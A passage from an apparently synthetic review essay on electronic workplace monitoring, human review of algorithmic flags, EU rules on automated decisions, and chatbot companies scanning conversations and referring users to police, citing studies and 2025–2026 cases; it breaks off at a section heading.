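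The result for rule-breaking is more surprising, since employers often introduce monitoring to stop it. Siegel and colleagues suggest that employees take monitoring as a sign of distrust and retaliate by loafing or wasting the company's resources. Alternatively, companies with more loafing may monitor their staff more. The estimate comes from 11 samples, only one of them from a laboratory, and relies on what employees reported about themselves or their coworkers, so it can't show which came first. *The Invisible Eye*, a study of two call centres, found no link between rule-breaking and how often supervisors used the monitoring data. Employees whose supervisors used the data more often also did better work, though good supervisors may simply use the data more.

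Monitoring can have effects even if its average effect on performance is zero. König (2024), in *Electronic Monitoring at Work*, suggests that opposing effects may cancel each other out. Scientific American describes a 2020 study in which electronically monitored truck drivers were less likely to exceed the daily limit on driving hours but more likely to crash. The article doesn't give the study's explanation, but drivers who can no longer exceed the limit might well drive faster to finish in time. Other employees make the software register activity when they aren't working, for example by tapping the keyboard now and then while reading a book at lunch.

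### Monitoring compared with what?

Siegel and colleagues included only studies that compared electronic monitoring with no monitoring, or that measured how much electronic monitoring people experienced. They excluded studies in which someone watched staff in person without electronic tools, so employers can't use these figures to choose between a machine and a person.

A meta-analysis of this kind compares electronic monitoring with no monitoring, so it can't show whether human supervision works better or worse than software. Suppose that workers in a call centre handle 100 calls a week when nobody monitors them, 100 when software does, and 110 when a supervisor walks around the room. The meta-analysis would correctly report that electronic monitoring has no effect, and it would report the same if the supervisor's presence had reduced the number to 90.

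Electronic monitoring also isn't always automated. When a manager listens to recorded calls, the monitoring is electronic, but a person does the analysis. Half the studies that Siegel and colleagues included date from 2009 or earlier, and the oldest is from 1986, so we can learn little about AI from the results.

### A manager or an algorithm

Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025), in *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, made the missing comparison for one kind of decision. They ran an online experiment, almost entirely with students, and analysed 244 pairs of a "worker" and a "manager". The worker had 90 seconds to drag up to 50 sliders to their exact midpoints, a dull task that takes effort. For each slider the worker placed correctly, the worker and the manager each earned 12 points, worth 6 cents.

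Before each of five rounds, the worker learned whether she had to reach a minimum number of sliders. If she missed it, she earned nothing for that round, but the manager still earned the usual amount. The minimum was 4, 13 or 26 sliders, depending on the group. For some pairs the manager decided whether to impose it, and for others an algorithm decided on the manager's behalf. Participants didn't know that the algorithm chose at random. A computer counted the sliders either way, so the experiment varied who decided to control the worker, not who watched her.

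In the first round, neither kind of control made a detectable difference. Over all five rounds, the workers placed 28.7 sliders on average, and the table compares each situation with having a manager who imposed no minimum.

| Who decided | No minimum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | (baseline) | 2.4 more sliders |
| Algorithm | 2.1 more sliders | 2.3 more sliders |

A minimum from the manager raised output by 2.4 sliders, or about 8%, while a minimum from the algorithm raised it by only 0.2, which could easily be chance. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling conclude that human control motivates people and algorithmic control doesn't, but the difference between the two effects narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058).

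The table also allows a less favourable interpretation of the manager's influence. Workers who faced a minimum did equally well regardless of who had imposed it, while those whose manager chose not to impose one did less than everyone else. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling had expected these workers to respond to the manager's trust with extra effort, but they apparently did not.

Both interpretations are uncertain. Workers in the algorithm condition had already placed 1.7 more sliders in a practice round, before the conditions differed, so they may have been faster to begin with. Managers chose when to impose a minimum, so they may have imposed it more often on workers who would have done well anyway. Raising the minimum from 4 sliders, which almost anyone can manage, to 26 made no reliable difference, although a harder target should make people work harder.

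Dorner and Fellner-Röhling cite a similar result from a laboratory experiment by Strobel (2025), in which people chose to make more effort when a human manager rather than an automated process set the threshold for a bonus. Strobel's participants only stated how much effort they would pay for and did no work. Still, the two experiments and the Zoom research, in which students came up with fewer ideas under a supposed AI, give some support to the idea that people try harder for a person.

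The slider workers' answers about their motivation would have misled an employer. On a 5-point scale, those with a human manager rated their motivation at 3.39 with a minimum and 4.01 without one, yet they placed more sliders with the minimum. Those with the algorithm rated their motivation about the same in both cases (3.81 and 3.83). Workers also rated the algorithm's decision to impose a minimum as slightly more benevolent than the manager's (58.0 against 51.3 out of 100), so these answers alone would favor the algorithm.

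### What happens to trust

After the slider task, each worker played a trust game with the same manager. The worker received 100 points and could send the manager any number of them. The researchers tripled whatever she sent, and the manager could return any amount. If she sent all 100 and he split the 300 evenly, both would gain, but he could also keep everything, so sending points meant trusting him to return a fair share.

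Workers sent 56 points on average. Having faced a minimum didn't reliably change the amount, but it did make them less likely to send anything. The second result depends on very few people, since only 23 of the 240 workers in the analysis sent nothing.

Dorner and Fellner-Röhling found no reliable difference in trust between workers who had faced the manager's minimum and those who had faced the algorithm's, even though managers in the algorithm condition had no say in the minimum. If this result holds up, employers can't protect their relationship with staff by leaving unpopular decisions to software, because staff will hold those decisions against them anyway. But so few people withheld trust that the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. It also doesn't establish that control by an algorithm, considered on its own, reduces trust.

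Lost trust could also make later monitoring harder to accept. In a survey by Brinson, employees who worried more about privacy felt more reactance, and those who felt more reactance disliked monitoring more. Employees who trusted their employer more viewed monitoring more favorably, and this relationship was stronger than the one between reactance and dislike. They may assume that their employer will use the data fairly, or they may work for considerate employers whose monitoring is less objectionable. A survey can't easily distinguish these explanations.

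An employer's explanation can matter as much as the monitoring itself. Scientific American describes a 2024 study of remote workers on the freelancing site Upwork, in which some were allowed to switch off their monitoring software. The top performers' productivity fell by nearly 20% when they got this permission without an explanation, but it didn't fall when they were told they had earned it through their impressive work. The drop suggests that monitoring had been keeping these workers productive, although the meta-analyses found an average effect of zero. That the explanation prevented the drop suggests that praise and trust can also keep them productive. The slider workers whose managers left them alone got no such message, which might be why they didn't try harder.

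### Better feedback from a source people distrust

Monitoring can also improve work by showing people what they are doing wrong. A machine might have an advantage over a busy manager because it can analyse every call an employee makes, while the manager hears only a few. But the employee may take the advice less seriously if she knows it came from a machine.

Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, used a field experiment to distinguish two effects of AI feedback on employees. The deployment effect is that AI improves the quality of feedback, which makes employees more productive. The disclosure effect is that employees think less of the feedback when they learn it comes from AI, and become less productive.

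An ordinary comparison between AI and human feedback mixes the effect of the feedback's quality with the effect of disclosing that AI produced it. To separate them, researchers need to vary the source of the feedback independently of what employees are told about it. If employees believe all the feedback comes from a manager, but AI produced some of it, any difference in their work must come from its quality. If they all receive AI feedback, but only some of them know it, any difference must come from the disclosure.

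Tong and colleagues found strong evidence of both effects. The same system can help or harm, depending on which effect is larger, and a survey of employees' opinions would mostly measure the second. Their result also gives a company that cares only about output an incentive to use the AI and hide it from employees. The reaction to the human listeners behind voice assistants suggests how employees might feel if they found out, although those users were upset to find people where they had expected only a machine.

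The experiment predates ChatGPT. AI can now give much more detailed feedback, so the benefit from its quality has probably grown. The harm from disclosing the use of AI may have grown or shrunk. Employees who use AI themselves may respect its advice more, or they may assume that a manager who sends them AI feedback couldn't be bothered to write any. In the experiment by Almog and colleagues, people wrote slightly worse captions when they expected ChatGPT to grade them than when they expected a human to. This suggests that disclosure does modest harm, but the caption writers were responding to the prospect of a grade and received no advice on how to improve.

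### Lying to a machine

Monitoring is meant to encourage honesty as well as effort. In *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal (2022) tested whether people cheat more when they deal with a machine than with a person. Across two experiments, 866 participants reported coin tosses to either a person or a machine and could earn more money by misreporting them.

Nobody could tell whether a particular participant was lying, because anyone can have a lucky run. But a large group tossing fair coins should win about 50% of the time. If the group reports winning 60%, somebody is cheating, and the size of the excess shows roughly how much.

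By this measure, people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine. Giving the machine human features didn't reduce the cheating. Participants who reported to a person were especially reluctant to claim very unlikely winning runs, which suggests they worried about looking dishonest. In the second experiment, people more inclined to cheat preferred to report to the machine when they had the choice.

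The tosses were private, so neither the person nor the machine could detect a lie. The experiments isolate the effect of having to lie to a person, and they don't show how people behave when software checks their claims. A program that only receives a timesheet or an expense claim is in much the same position as the machine in the experiments, unlike one that compares the claim with the receipts.

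Monitoring may deter people less if it is made less intrusive and easier to accept. In several of the earlier experiments, people worried less about making a bad impression on a machine than on a person. This helps when a doctor wants a patient to admit to heavy drinking, but when an employer wants an honest expense claim, the fear of making a bad impression may be part of what keeps people honest.

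Software can make up for this by catching more people. Suppose an employee could gain $50 by padding a claim but must pay $100 if she is caught. If a person catches her, she also suffers embarrassment that she would pay another $100 to avoid.

| Who checks | Chance of getting caught | Cost if caught | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 10% | $200 | $20 |
| Software that catches as many | 10% | $100 | $10 |
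| Software that catches more | 60% | $100 | $60 |

Software that catches no more people than the human monitor did halves the expected penalty for cheating. If it catches six in ten cheaters, cheating is no longer worthwhile. This calculation leaves out the discomfort of lying to someone's face, which seems to have restrained Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal's participants even though they couldn't be caught. It also assumes that employees know how good the software is. Someone who thinks it is easy to fool may cheat however many people it catches.

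An employer could bring the embarrassment back by letting managers see what the software finds. FAU's *How social context can change perceptions of electronic performance monitoring* (2025), a summary from a German university, describes a study in which 886 people imagined being monitored. They felt a greater invasion of privacy, more anxiety about evaluation and less acceptance when managers had access to the data. The study comes close to the test missing from the earlier research on fear of judgement, because it varied who could see the results rather than whether a machine collected them. It suggests that much of the advantage of machine monitoring depends on managers not seeing the results, which an employer can hardly promise if the software is meant to deter misconduct.

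Some monitoring can work without deterring anyone. According to Scientific American, an Australian mining company cut fatigue-related accidents to almost zero with headbands that track brainwaves. A tired driver isn't trying to get away with anything, so it makes little difference whether being monitored by a headband would embarrass her.

### How workers describe it

Workers who spoke to reporters in 2026 rarely described a machine acting alone. For the Associated Press article *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026), Bussewitz interviewed Lannie Duong, a pharmacist whose clinic tracked the length of her calls and appointments. Duong often needed interpreters for patients who spoke little English, and her employer questioned in her performance evaluations why she took so long. She felt "not trusted, not appreciated, almost completely hopeless", went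 on medical leave and later lost her job. The system presumably measured the times correctly. Her complaint is an example of decontextualisation, but the people evaluating her could have asked about the interpreters.

Arianna Anaya, who taught college writing, told Bussewitz that an administrator had been reading her students' essays and her comments on them through the college's learning software. The students often wrote about abuse, eating disorders and family trauma. A colleague printed out her comments and criticised their casual tone. A few months later her contract wasn't renewed, though she doesn't know exactly why. The software gave people access to writing they would otherwise have had to ask for, but didn't analyse it. She felt "quite paranoid" because people were reading it.

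AI can now do more of the analysis. Early in 2026 Burger King announced Patty, a chatbot in employees' headsets that tracks whether cashiers say "please" and "thank you". A supervisor could already listen for the same words, but not at every till all day. Scientific American also quotes a postal worker who complained on Reddit in 2025 that carriers are "tracked down to the second" and have to account for things like needing the restroom.

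A handful of complaints can't show how common such experiences are, but Scientific American also describes a 2024 survey of more than 3,500 Canadian workers. Those who thought their employer was monitoring them reported more pressure and stress, and less autonomy and privacy. However, stressful workplaces may monitor more, and workers under pressure may be quicker to suspect monitoring.

Surveys like this also depend on workers knowing whether they are monitored. Some American states, including New York and Connecticut, require employers to tell staff, but elsewhere it can be hard to find out. Common programs such as Microsoft Office and Zoom have tracking features that an employer may have switched on. Employees who don't know about the tracking can't feel stressed by it or object to it in a survey, and it can't deter them from anything.

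## Errors, appeals and the human reviewer

Some people don't learn that software is monitoring them until it flags something they did. If the flag is wrong, they probably care more about getting it corrected than about being watched. The Florida student whose exam Honorlock flagged got to explain herself only after her professor had given her a zero. She objected to both the grade and the way the college had reached it.

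### Hearing people out

Procedural justice is the fairness of how an authority reaches a decision, as opposed to the fairness of the decision itself. The psychologist Tom Tyler and others have found that people judge courts, police forces and other authorities largely by whether they listen, treat everyone neutrally and give reasons. People who consider an authority legitimate are also more willing to accept a result they dislike. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, give the example of the US Supreme Court, which settled the disputed presidential election of 2000 without measurable damage to its standing. A monitor that makes mistakes needs to be seen as legitimate, because everyone it wrongly flags will dislike the result.

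Automated monitoring is weakest at giving people a chance to explain themselves. The software classifies what someone wrote or did before she knows there is anything to explain, so she can only object afterwards. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, told 267 people that a bank's algorithm had refused a loan to a customer called Kim. Participants considered the procedure much fairer if Kim could contest the decision. But they still thought Kim had little voice, with average ratings of −0.81 or −0.65 on a scale from −3 to 3, depending on the type of appeal, compared with −1.84 without an appeal. They were similarly doubtful that Kim could influence the outcome.

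Simple changes to a reporting form can make people feel more involved. In *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (Shim and Jhaver, 2024), 2,936 Americans reported an offensive post using one of 54 versions of a form. People felt they had more of a voice when the form included a comment box, and they found the process more transparent when it displayed the platform's rules. However, the participants were all reporting someone else, and a person accused of breaking the rules may want more than a comment box.

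People see software as more neutral than human reviewers because they assume it has no friends or enemies. It can still treat people unequally, as the exam program did when it flagged students with darker skin more often. Software can also give reasons instantly, at least when the rule is simple, such as a minimum age for accounts. When a program has learned from thousands of examples, the best available reason may be that a message resembles others that people labelled as threats. Shim and Jhaver cite complaints that platforms often don't tell users which rule they broke, or whether a person or an algorithm removed their post.

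Interviews suggest that people also want some kindness from whoever decides about them. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a qualitative study in four countries, found that people thought algorithms made decisions less flexible and less compassionate.

### Who removes the post

Social media companies handle too many posts for people to check them all, so researchers have often used content moderation to study how people react to automated decisions. Molina and Sundar (2022), in *When AI moderates online content*, asked 676 people about a system that classified posts for hate speech and suicidal thoughts. Each participant read that the moderator was an AI, a person or both. Participants trusted the AI as much as the person. According to Penn State's *Users trust AI as much as humans for flagging problematic content*, they trusted the AI more if they associated machines with accuracy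 and objectivity, and less if they thought of machines as unable to judge nuance.

Participants who could add words to the list the AI used to classify posts trusted the AI as much as a human editor, which fits the idea that people want a say. The experiment had 18 versions with only about 38 participants each, so its results for individual versions are less certain than its overall comparison of AI and people.

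Pan and colleagues compared more kinds of moderator. They showed 93 American Facebook users four real posts each and said that a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users had decided whether to remove them. The researchers had actually assigned the decisions at random. Participants answered five questions about each process, such as whether they trusted it and whether it should have the authority to decide. Their answers were combined into a score with a range of 20 points.

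The expert panel scored 1.81 points higher than the algorithm and 1.68 higher than the jury. The algorithm scored 0.78 points lower than the contractor, a difference that could easily be chance in such a small sample. At the end, participants chose the most and least trustworthy and impartial of the four. (A few named more than one.)

| | Most trustworthy | Least trustworthy | Most impartial | Least impartial |
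|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | 14% | 35% | 9% | 46% |
| Algorithm | 30% | 34% | 51% | 13% |
| Expert panel | 41% | 9% | 28% | 8% |
| Jury of users | 28% | 27% | 18% | 36% |

About half the participants considered the algorithm the most impartial, but a third considered it the least trustworthy, mostly because they thought it couldn't understand people or performed badly. Many disliked the contractor because they thought one person would apply his own opinions. Adding a human reviewer may therefore reassure people less than a company hopes if the reviewer is a contractor working alone.

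Whether participants agreed with a decision mattered far more than who had made it, changing the score by up to 7.4 points. Pan and colleagues deliberately chose posts that people disagreed about, which probably made agreement matter more than it usually would. The participants were also bystanders. Someone who has lost her account over a harmless joke disagrees with the decision, and probably won't feel much better if she learns that an expert made it.

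People seem less willing to leave ambiguous cases to AI. In a Cornell University experiment described by Newswise, either an AI or a person moderated harassing comments on an imitation social network for sharing pictures of food. Participants questioned the AI's decision more than the person's when it was unclear whether a comment was harassment, but not when it obviously was. A general survey question about AI moderation could miss this difference, because respondents may be thinking of the obvious cases, while most mistakes happen in the ambiguous ones.

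### After a bot removes a post

The largest study measured people's behavior rather than their opinions. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) examined 11.8 million messages from 2021 to 2025 that told Reddit users why a moderator had removed their post. From each user's later activity, they estimated the probability that the user had sharply cut back on posting, which they call self-censorship. Compared with messages from a bot, this probability was 7.2 percentage points higher when the message came from a moderator's personal account and 8.5 points higher when it came from an account shared by a team of moderators. Zhou and colleagues think that people take a removal less personally when a bot is responsible, which is roughly what we would expect if people fear being judged.

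But bots and people remove different things. More than half the bots' messages were about the user's account, for example that it was too new. Only 0.5% concerned harmful or illegal content, compared with 3.8% of messages from moderators' personal accounts and 7% from team accounts. The gap remained when Zhou and colleagues compared removals for the same type of violation, and was wider for harmful content. But within each type, bots probably handle the clear-cut cases and leave the difficult ones to people. Some of the users who went quiet after a moderator stepped in may also have been trolls the community was glad to lose.

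Messages with longer explanations were associated with more repeat violations, especially after harmful posts. This may be because moderators write more to users they expect to cause trouble, but the result is still a reason not to assume that more explanation always helps.

### Less outrage at the same unfairness

In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, Bigman and colleagues (2022) found that people felt less outrage about gender discrimination in hiring when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had. Participants were also less likely to find the company legally liable when an algorithm was responsible. *We're More Comfortable With Discrimination When It Is Done By Algorithms*, a summary of the research, reports that it included eight experiments with over 3,900 participants from Canada, Norway and the United States.

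Bigman and colleagues suggest that people are less outraged by discrimination from an algorithm than from a person because they don't think a machine can be motivated by prejudice. In one of their experiments, people were more outraged if they learned that male programmers at a company known for sexism had created the algorithm. In another, Norwegian tech workers who said they knew more about AI were still less outraged by an algorithm than by a person.

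Lower outrage doesn't make an algorithm fair. A woman denied a job because of her sex is no better off if software rejected her. The experiments kept the injustice the same, so the difference in outrage must come from what people believed about the person or algorithm that caused it. An algorithm could even do more harm, because a biased program can reject women at every company that uses it, not just those who apply to one prejudiced manager.

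Low outrage may also let mistakes continue, because companies learn about some of them through complaints. A monitoring system that attracts few complaints could be accurate, or the people it wrongs might not know whom to blame. Bigman and colleagues similarly worry that people may be less inclined to act together against discrimination when algorithms cause it.

People sometimes judge algorithms more harshly than humans. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 participants, who thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a person who had done the same thing. These results conflict with findings that people are more lenient toward algorithms, but in both sets of results, people's reactions depended on the motive they imagined, which is a poor guide to how often a system makes mistakes or whom it harms.

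### When almost every flag is wrong

Suppose a chatbot company checks 10 million conversations, of which 100 are dangerous. Its detector catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |
| Flagged | 90 | about 10,000 | about 10,090 |
| Missed or left alone | 10 | about 9,989,900 | about 9,989,910 |

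Only 90 of the detector's 10,090 flags, or about 0.9%, are correct, so it flags about 111 harmless conversations for every dangerous one it finds. Harmless conversations outnumber dangerous ones by almost 100,000 to 1, so even a tiny error rate produces thousands of false positives.

Even if the detector caught all 100 dangerous conversations, the share of correct flags would rise only to about 1%. For half the flags to be right, the detector would have to wrongly flag 1 harmless conversation in about 111,000, instead of 1 in 1,000. The company could also set a higher threshold for flagging. If that cut the number of harmless conversations flagged to 1,000 but the detector caught only 60 dangerous ones, about 6% of its flags would be right and it would miss 40 dangerous conversations instead of 10.

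The risk to each user adds up over time. If the errors were random, someone who had 1,000 harmless conversations in a year would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag. In practice, the detector would probably flag the same people repeatedly, such as a crime novelist or a nurse who asks about overdoses, and never flag most others.

If the company suspended every user it flagged, and each conversation came from a different user, it would suspend about 10,000 harmless people to stop 90 dangerous ones. The usual solution is human review. Reviewing all 10,090 conversations would take about 500 hours at three minutes each.

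### The return of the human reader

A human reviewer brings back some of the discretion that people find lacking in an algorithm. She can recognise that a threat is dialogue from a novel and dismiss the flag. But she has to read the conversation to do this, and many people found automated monitoring tolerable because no person would read what they wrote. In the example, strangers read about 10,000 harmless conversations. Many of these are likely to be unusually private, because the harmless conversations that most resemble dangerous ones include those in which people describe abuse, violent fantasies or thoughts of suicide.

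The company can reduce the intrusion by limiting what the reviewer sees. Hiding the user's name barely hinders the review and may spare her some embarrassment. Showing only the flagged sentence protects her more, but it also deprives the reviewer of context. "I'm going to kill him tonight" could come from a murderer, a novelist or someone playing a video game, and the reviewer may have to read much more to find out which.

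Alternatively, the company could act on flags automatically and offer human review only to people who appeal. If one in ten of the wrongly flagged users appealed, staff would read about 1,000 harmless conversations instead of 10,000, and each of those users would have asked them to. This could work for a deleted post, which the platform can restore the next day. It would work far less well for a report to the police or the loss of an account that someone needs for work, because the harm comes before the appeal. The 9,000 who did not appeal would be left with the penalty, including some who did not want a stranger to read their conversation.

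Researchers have mostly studied one side of this trade-off, asking whether a human decision-maker makes the process seem fairer. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) described to 223 people a city that used AI to find illegal holiday rentals, based on a system proposed in Amsterdam. In one version the AI made the decision, and in the other it flagged suspicious addresses for a human official to decide on. Participants rated the version with the official 1.25 points fairer on a 7-point scale, a large difference. They also rated it more competent and benevolent, although benevolence was still below the midpoint (−0.49 with the official and −1.68 without, on a scale from −3 to 3).

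Some participants read that the AI used footage from doorbell or street cameras instead of public records. This made no reliable difference to how honest and principled they thought the decision-maker was. But Yurrita and colleagues didn't ask how intrusive the system felt, or whether people would mind an official seeing the footage, so the study can't show whether the gain in fairness outweighs the loss of privacy.

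The earlier loan study, by the same lead researcher, found no benefit from human oversight. Participants even thought it made the bank's process slightly less consistent and more open to bias. The two studies may have reached different results because the city official made the final decision on every flagged address, whereas the bank's employee stepped in only when the algorithm was unsure. In Newman and colleagues' bonus experiment, people also cared little about human involvement unless staff made the decision.

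People may also want a human reviewer because they think a human is easier to persuade. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) found in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* that people with a stronger desire for control over their lives more strongly preferred human reviewers to algorithmic ones. A reviewer who can be persuaded would appeal to guilty people as much as to innocent ones, so a preference for human review doesn't show that people expect it to be more accurate.

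### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Human review protects people only if reviewers overrule the software when it is wrong. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 40 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms, and concluded from the available evidence that people can't provide the oversight these policies require. Green also objects that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the human in charge, who may have little chance of noticing an error.

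Human reviewers can miss errors because they lack time. Green told the Financial Times that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule (Ford School, 2025). Another cause is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too much. Reviewers also can't correct anything they don't look at, and at ProctorU most videos of flagged behaviour went unopened.

Later evidence is less one-sided. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. The last involved 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. This counts against the idea that people defer especially to machines, but they can also defer too much to experts. In the second experiment, participants followed advice from either source more readily when it matched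 a stereotype about the person concerned. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because the study took place soon after a Dutch scandal over an algorithm that had discriminated against parents claiming childcare benefits.

Clearer guidelines may have helped Duolingo's proctors, who eventually rejected 71% of the fake alerts. But reviewers need to do much better than that when the danger is rare. If they rejected 71% of the 10,000 false positives in the chatbot example, they would wrongly confirm 2,900. If they rejected 95%, they would confirm 500 harmless conversations and at most 90 dangerous ones, so most of the people the company acted against would still be innocent.

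Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for particular objects, much as airport staff check bags. They missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only 1 in 100 did. Just under 1 in 100 of the flagged conversations in the example is dangerous, so a reviewer may well dismiss a real threat after just dismissing a hundred false alarms.

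A company can measure both kinds of mistake by adding cases with known answers to its reviewers' work, as Duolingo did with false alerts. Without such a test, it can't learn much from how often reviewers agree with the software, because frequent agreement could mean either that the flags are accurate or that reviewers approve them without much thought. Yet human review is becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the United States, according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026).

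### What European law requires now

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

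These rights resemble what people want from a fair procedure, but they depend on the word "solely". If a person makes the final decision, Article 22 generally doesn't apply. One criticism, published in Tech Policy Press, is that companies can avoid the article's protections merely by setting up a human review department. A token reviewer shouldn't be enough, because the reviewer is supposed to have the competence and authority to change the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply to a flag that reviewers almost always approve, though the case did not concern monitoring.

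The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise among EU governments had dropped the change. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* still listed the package as a proposal in spring 2026, so the original Article 22 was still in force then.

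The EU's AI Act sets further requirements for "high-risk" systems, which do not yet apply. Developers will have to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, guard against automation bias and override them. Organisations that use them will have to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. The high-risk category includes software that monitors workers' performance or detects cheating in exams, as well as some policing tools.

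These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment delaying them took effect on 27 July. According to the National Law Review, they will now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas like employment, education and law enforcement. Some of the Act's bans already apply, including one on software that infers people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

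Content moderation isn't on the AI Act's high-risk list, but the EU's Digital Services Act bars all but small social media platforms from deciding appeals by automated means alone. A student flagged by exam software has no equivalent right. Article 22 of the GDPR may help her if the software alone decides that she cheated, but not if her professor watches the recording and makes a genuine decision, even a bad one.

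## Companies that scan private messages and chatbot conversations

Companies that run chatbots use software to look for dangerous conversations and staff to check what it finds. If the staff think someone may get hurt, they can tell the police without waiting for a request. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) calls this "proactive referral". To get a search warrant, the police need a reason to suspect someone before they read her messages, whereas in a proactive referral the suspicion comes from a company's scan of everyone's conversations.

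### From the conversation to the courtroom

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives the fullest public description of how a company monitors chatbot conversations. Software searches ChatGPT conversations for signs of violence and other breaches of the rules. Trained staff then read the flagged messages and those around them, because software can detect a warning sign without understanding what the user meant. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case for closer investigation. If OpenAI sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", it notifies the police. Users can appeal against a ban, but OpenAI describes no way to challenge a referral to the police, who may arrive before the user knows about it.

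Cheon and colleagues divide the process into five stages:

| Stage | Who receives the conversation | What they use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The chatbot | Writing a reply |
| Detection | The company's software | Looking for danger or rule-breaking |
| Review | The company's staff | Deciding whether to tell the police |
| Referral | The police | Preventing harm |
| Later use | Prosecutors and courts | Punishing the user |

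They judge each stage by contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. In this theory, the setting in which people share information shapes how they expect it to be passed on. A patient who shows her doctor a rash expects him to discuss it with a dermatologist. If he told her employer, he would violate her privacy, even though he would be telling only one person in either case.

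The theory describes each flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the kind of information and the conditions under which it moves, such as consent or a legal duty. If any of these changes, the flow needs a new justification. So even if a company has a good reason to share a conversation with the police to prevent a shooting, a prosecutor needs a separate reason to use it in court.

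The purpose of monitoring also matters, as it did in the call-centre study. A user could accept software that scans her messages for threats but object to the same software scanning them on behalf of advertisers.

Chatbots are too new for people to have settled expectations about them, so Cheon and colleagues propose their own principle that a company should use conversations only to write replies unless it can justify doing more. They acknowledge that this is a value judgement and not a finding about what users expect. Someone who cares more about preventing attacks could start from the opposite principle and ask the company to justify staying silent.

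### The account in Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI suspended the account of a user who had discussed gun violence with ChatGPT. The company's software had flagged the account and its staff had reviewed it, but they did not tell the police because they found no credible and imminent plan. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

According to Cheon and colleagues, OpenAI told the Canadian government later that month that it had loosened its criteria. It can now refer a user who has not stated a target, a weapon or a time. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April and said he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". A few days later, OpenAI published its description of the referral process, which did not mention Tumbler Ridge.

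Better detection would not have changed the outcome, because the software had already flagged the account and reviewers had seen it. OpenAI's staff decided that the user fell below the threshold for contacting the police. With a lower threshold, police might have visited the user eight months before the shooting, although nobody can know whether they would have prevented it.

The case also can't show where the threshold should be. Suppose OpenAI had banned 500 users that year for equally alarming conversations. With a threshold low enough to catch the killer, it would also have sent the police to 499 other people, perhaps including some who were writing fiction or venting. Many people would accept that to save eight lives, but they would need to know the real number to decide, and OpenAI has not published it.

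### An arrest in Florida

According to an arrest report, a 30-year-old woman in Florida told Anthropic's chatbot Claude on 26 September 2026 that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) says that early the next morning she allegedly mentioned getting a new gun and called the situation a "last chance". The report says that Anthropic's systems flagged the messages, and that a team of people reviewed them because they were so serious and contacted the police.

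Deputies arrested her at home without incident. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* that she faces a felony charge under a Florida law against written threats of a mass shooting or terrorism. According to the sheriff, she later said she used AI like a "diary".

As of 5 October, Anthropic had not commented on the case. Its privacy policy allows it to share data with the police to prevent serious harm, and it has said it uses both software and human reviewers. Both are consistent with the arrest report but don't confirm it. The account of what happened inside Anthropic therefore comes from the sheriff's office, which was also the target of the alleged threat.

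If the arrest report is accurate, the decision to refer her was easier than the one about the Tumbler Ridge account, because she had named a target and mentioned a weapon. The charge is harder to assess. Cheon and colleagues point out that some laws against threats assume that another person received the threat or could have seen it. Someone who writes the same words in a paper diary hasn't threatened anybody. A user who knows that staff can read her conversations has perhaps communicated with them, but one who believes she is alone with a program presumably doesn't mean to frighten anyone.

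Cheon and colleagues propose that a judge decide separately whether the state may use a referred conversation to punish the user for the conversation itself. They take the idea from an American rule that restricts the use of addiction-treatment records in criminal cases. Prosecutors could still use the conversation under the ordinary rules as evidence of another crime, such as an actual attack.

### Two hundred referrals

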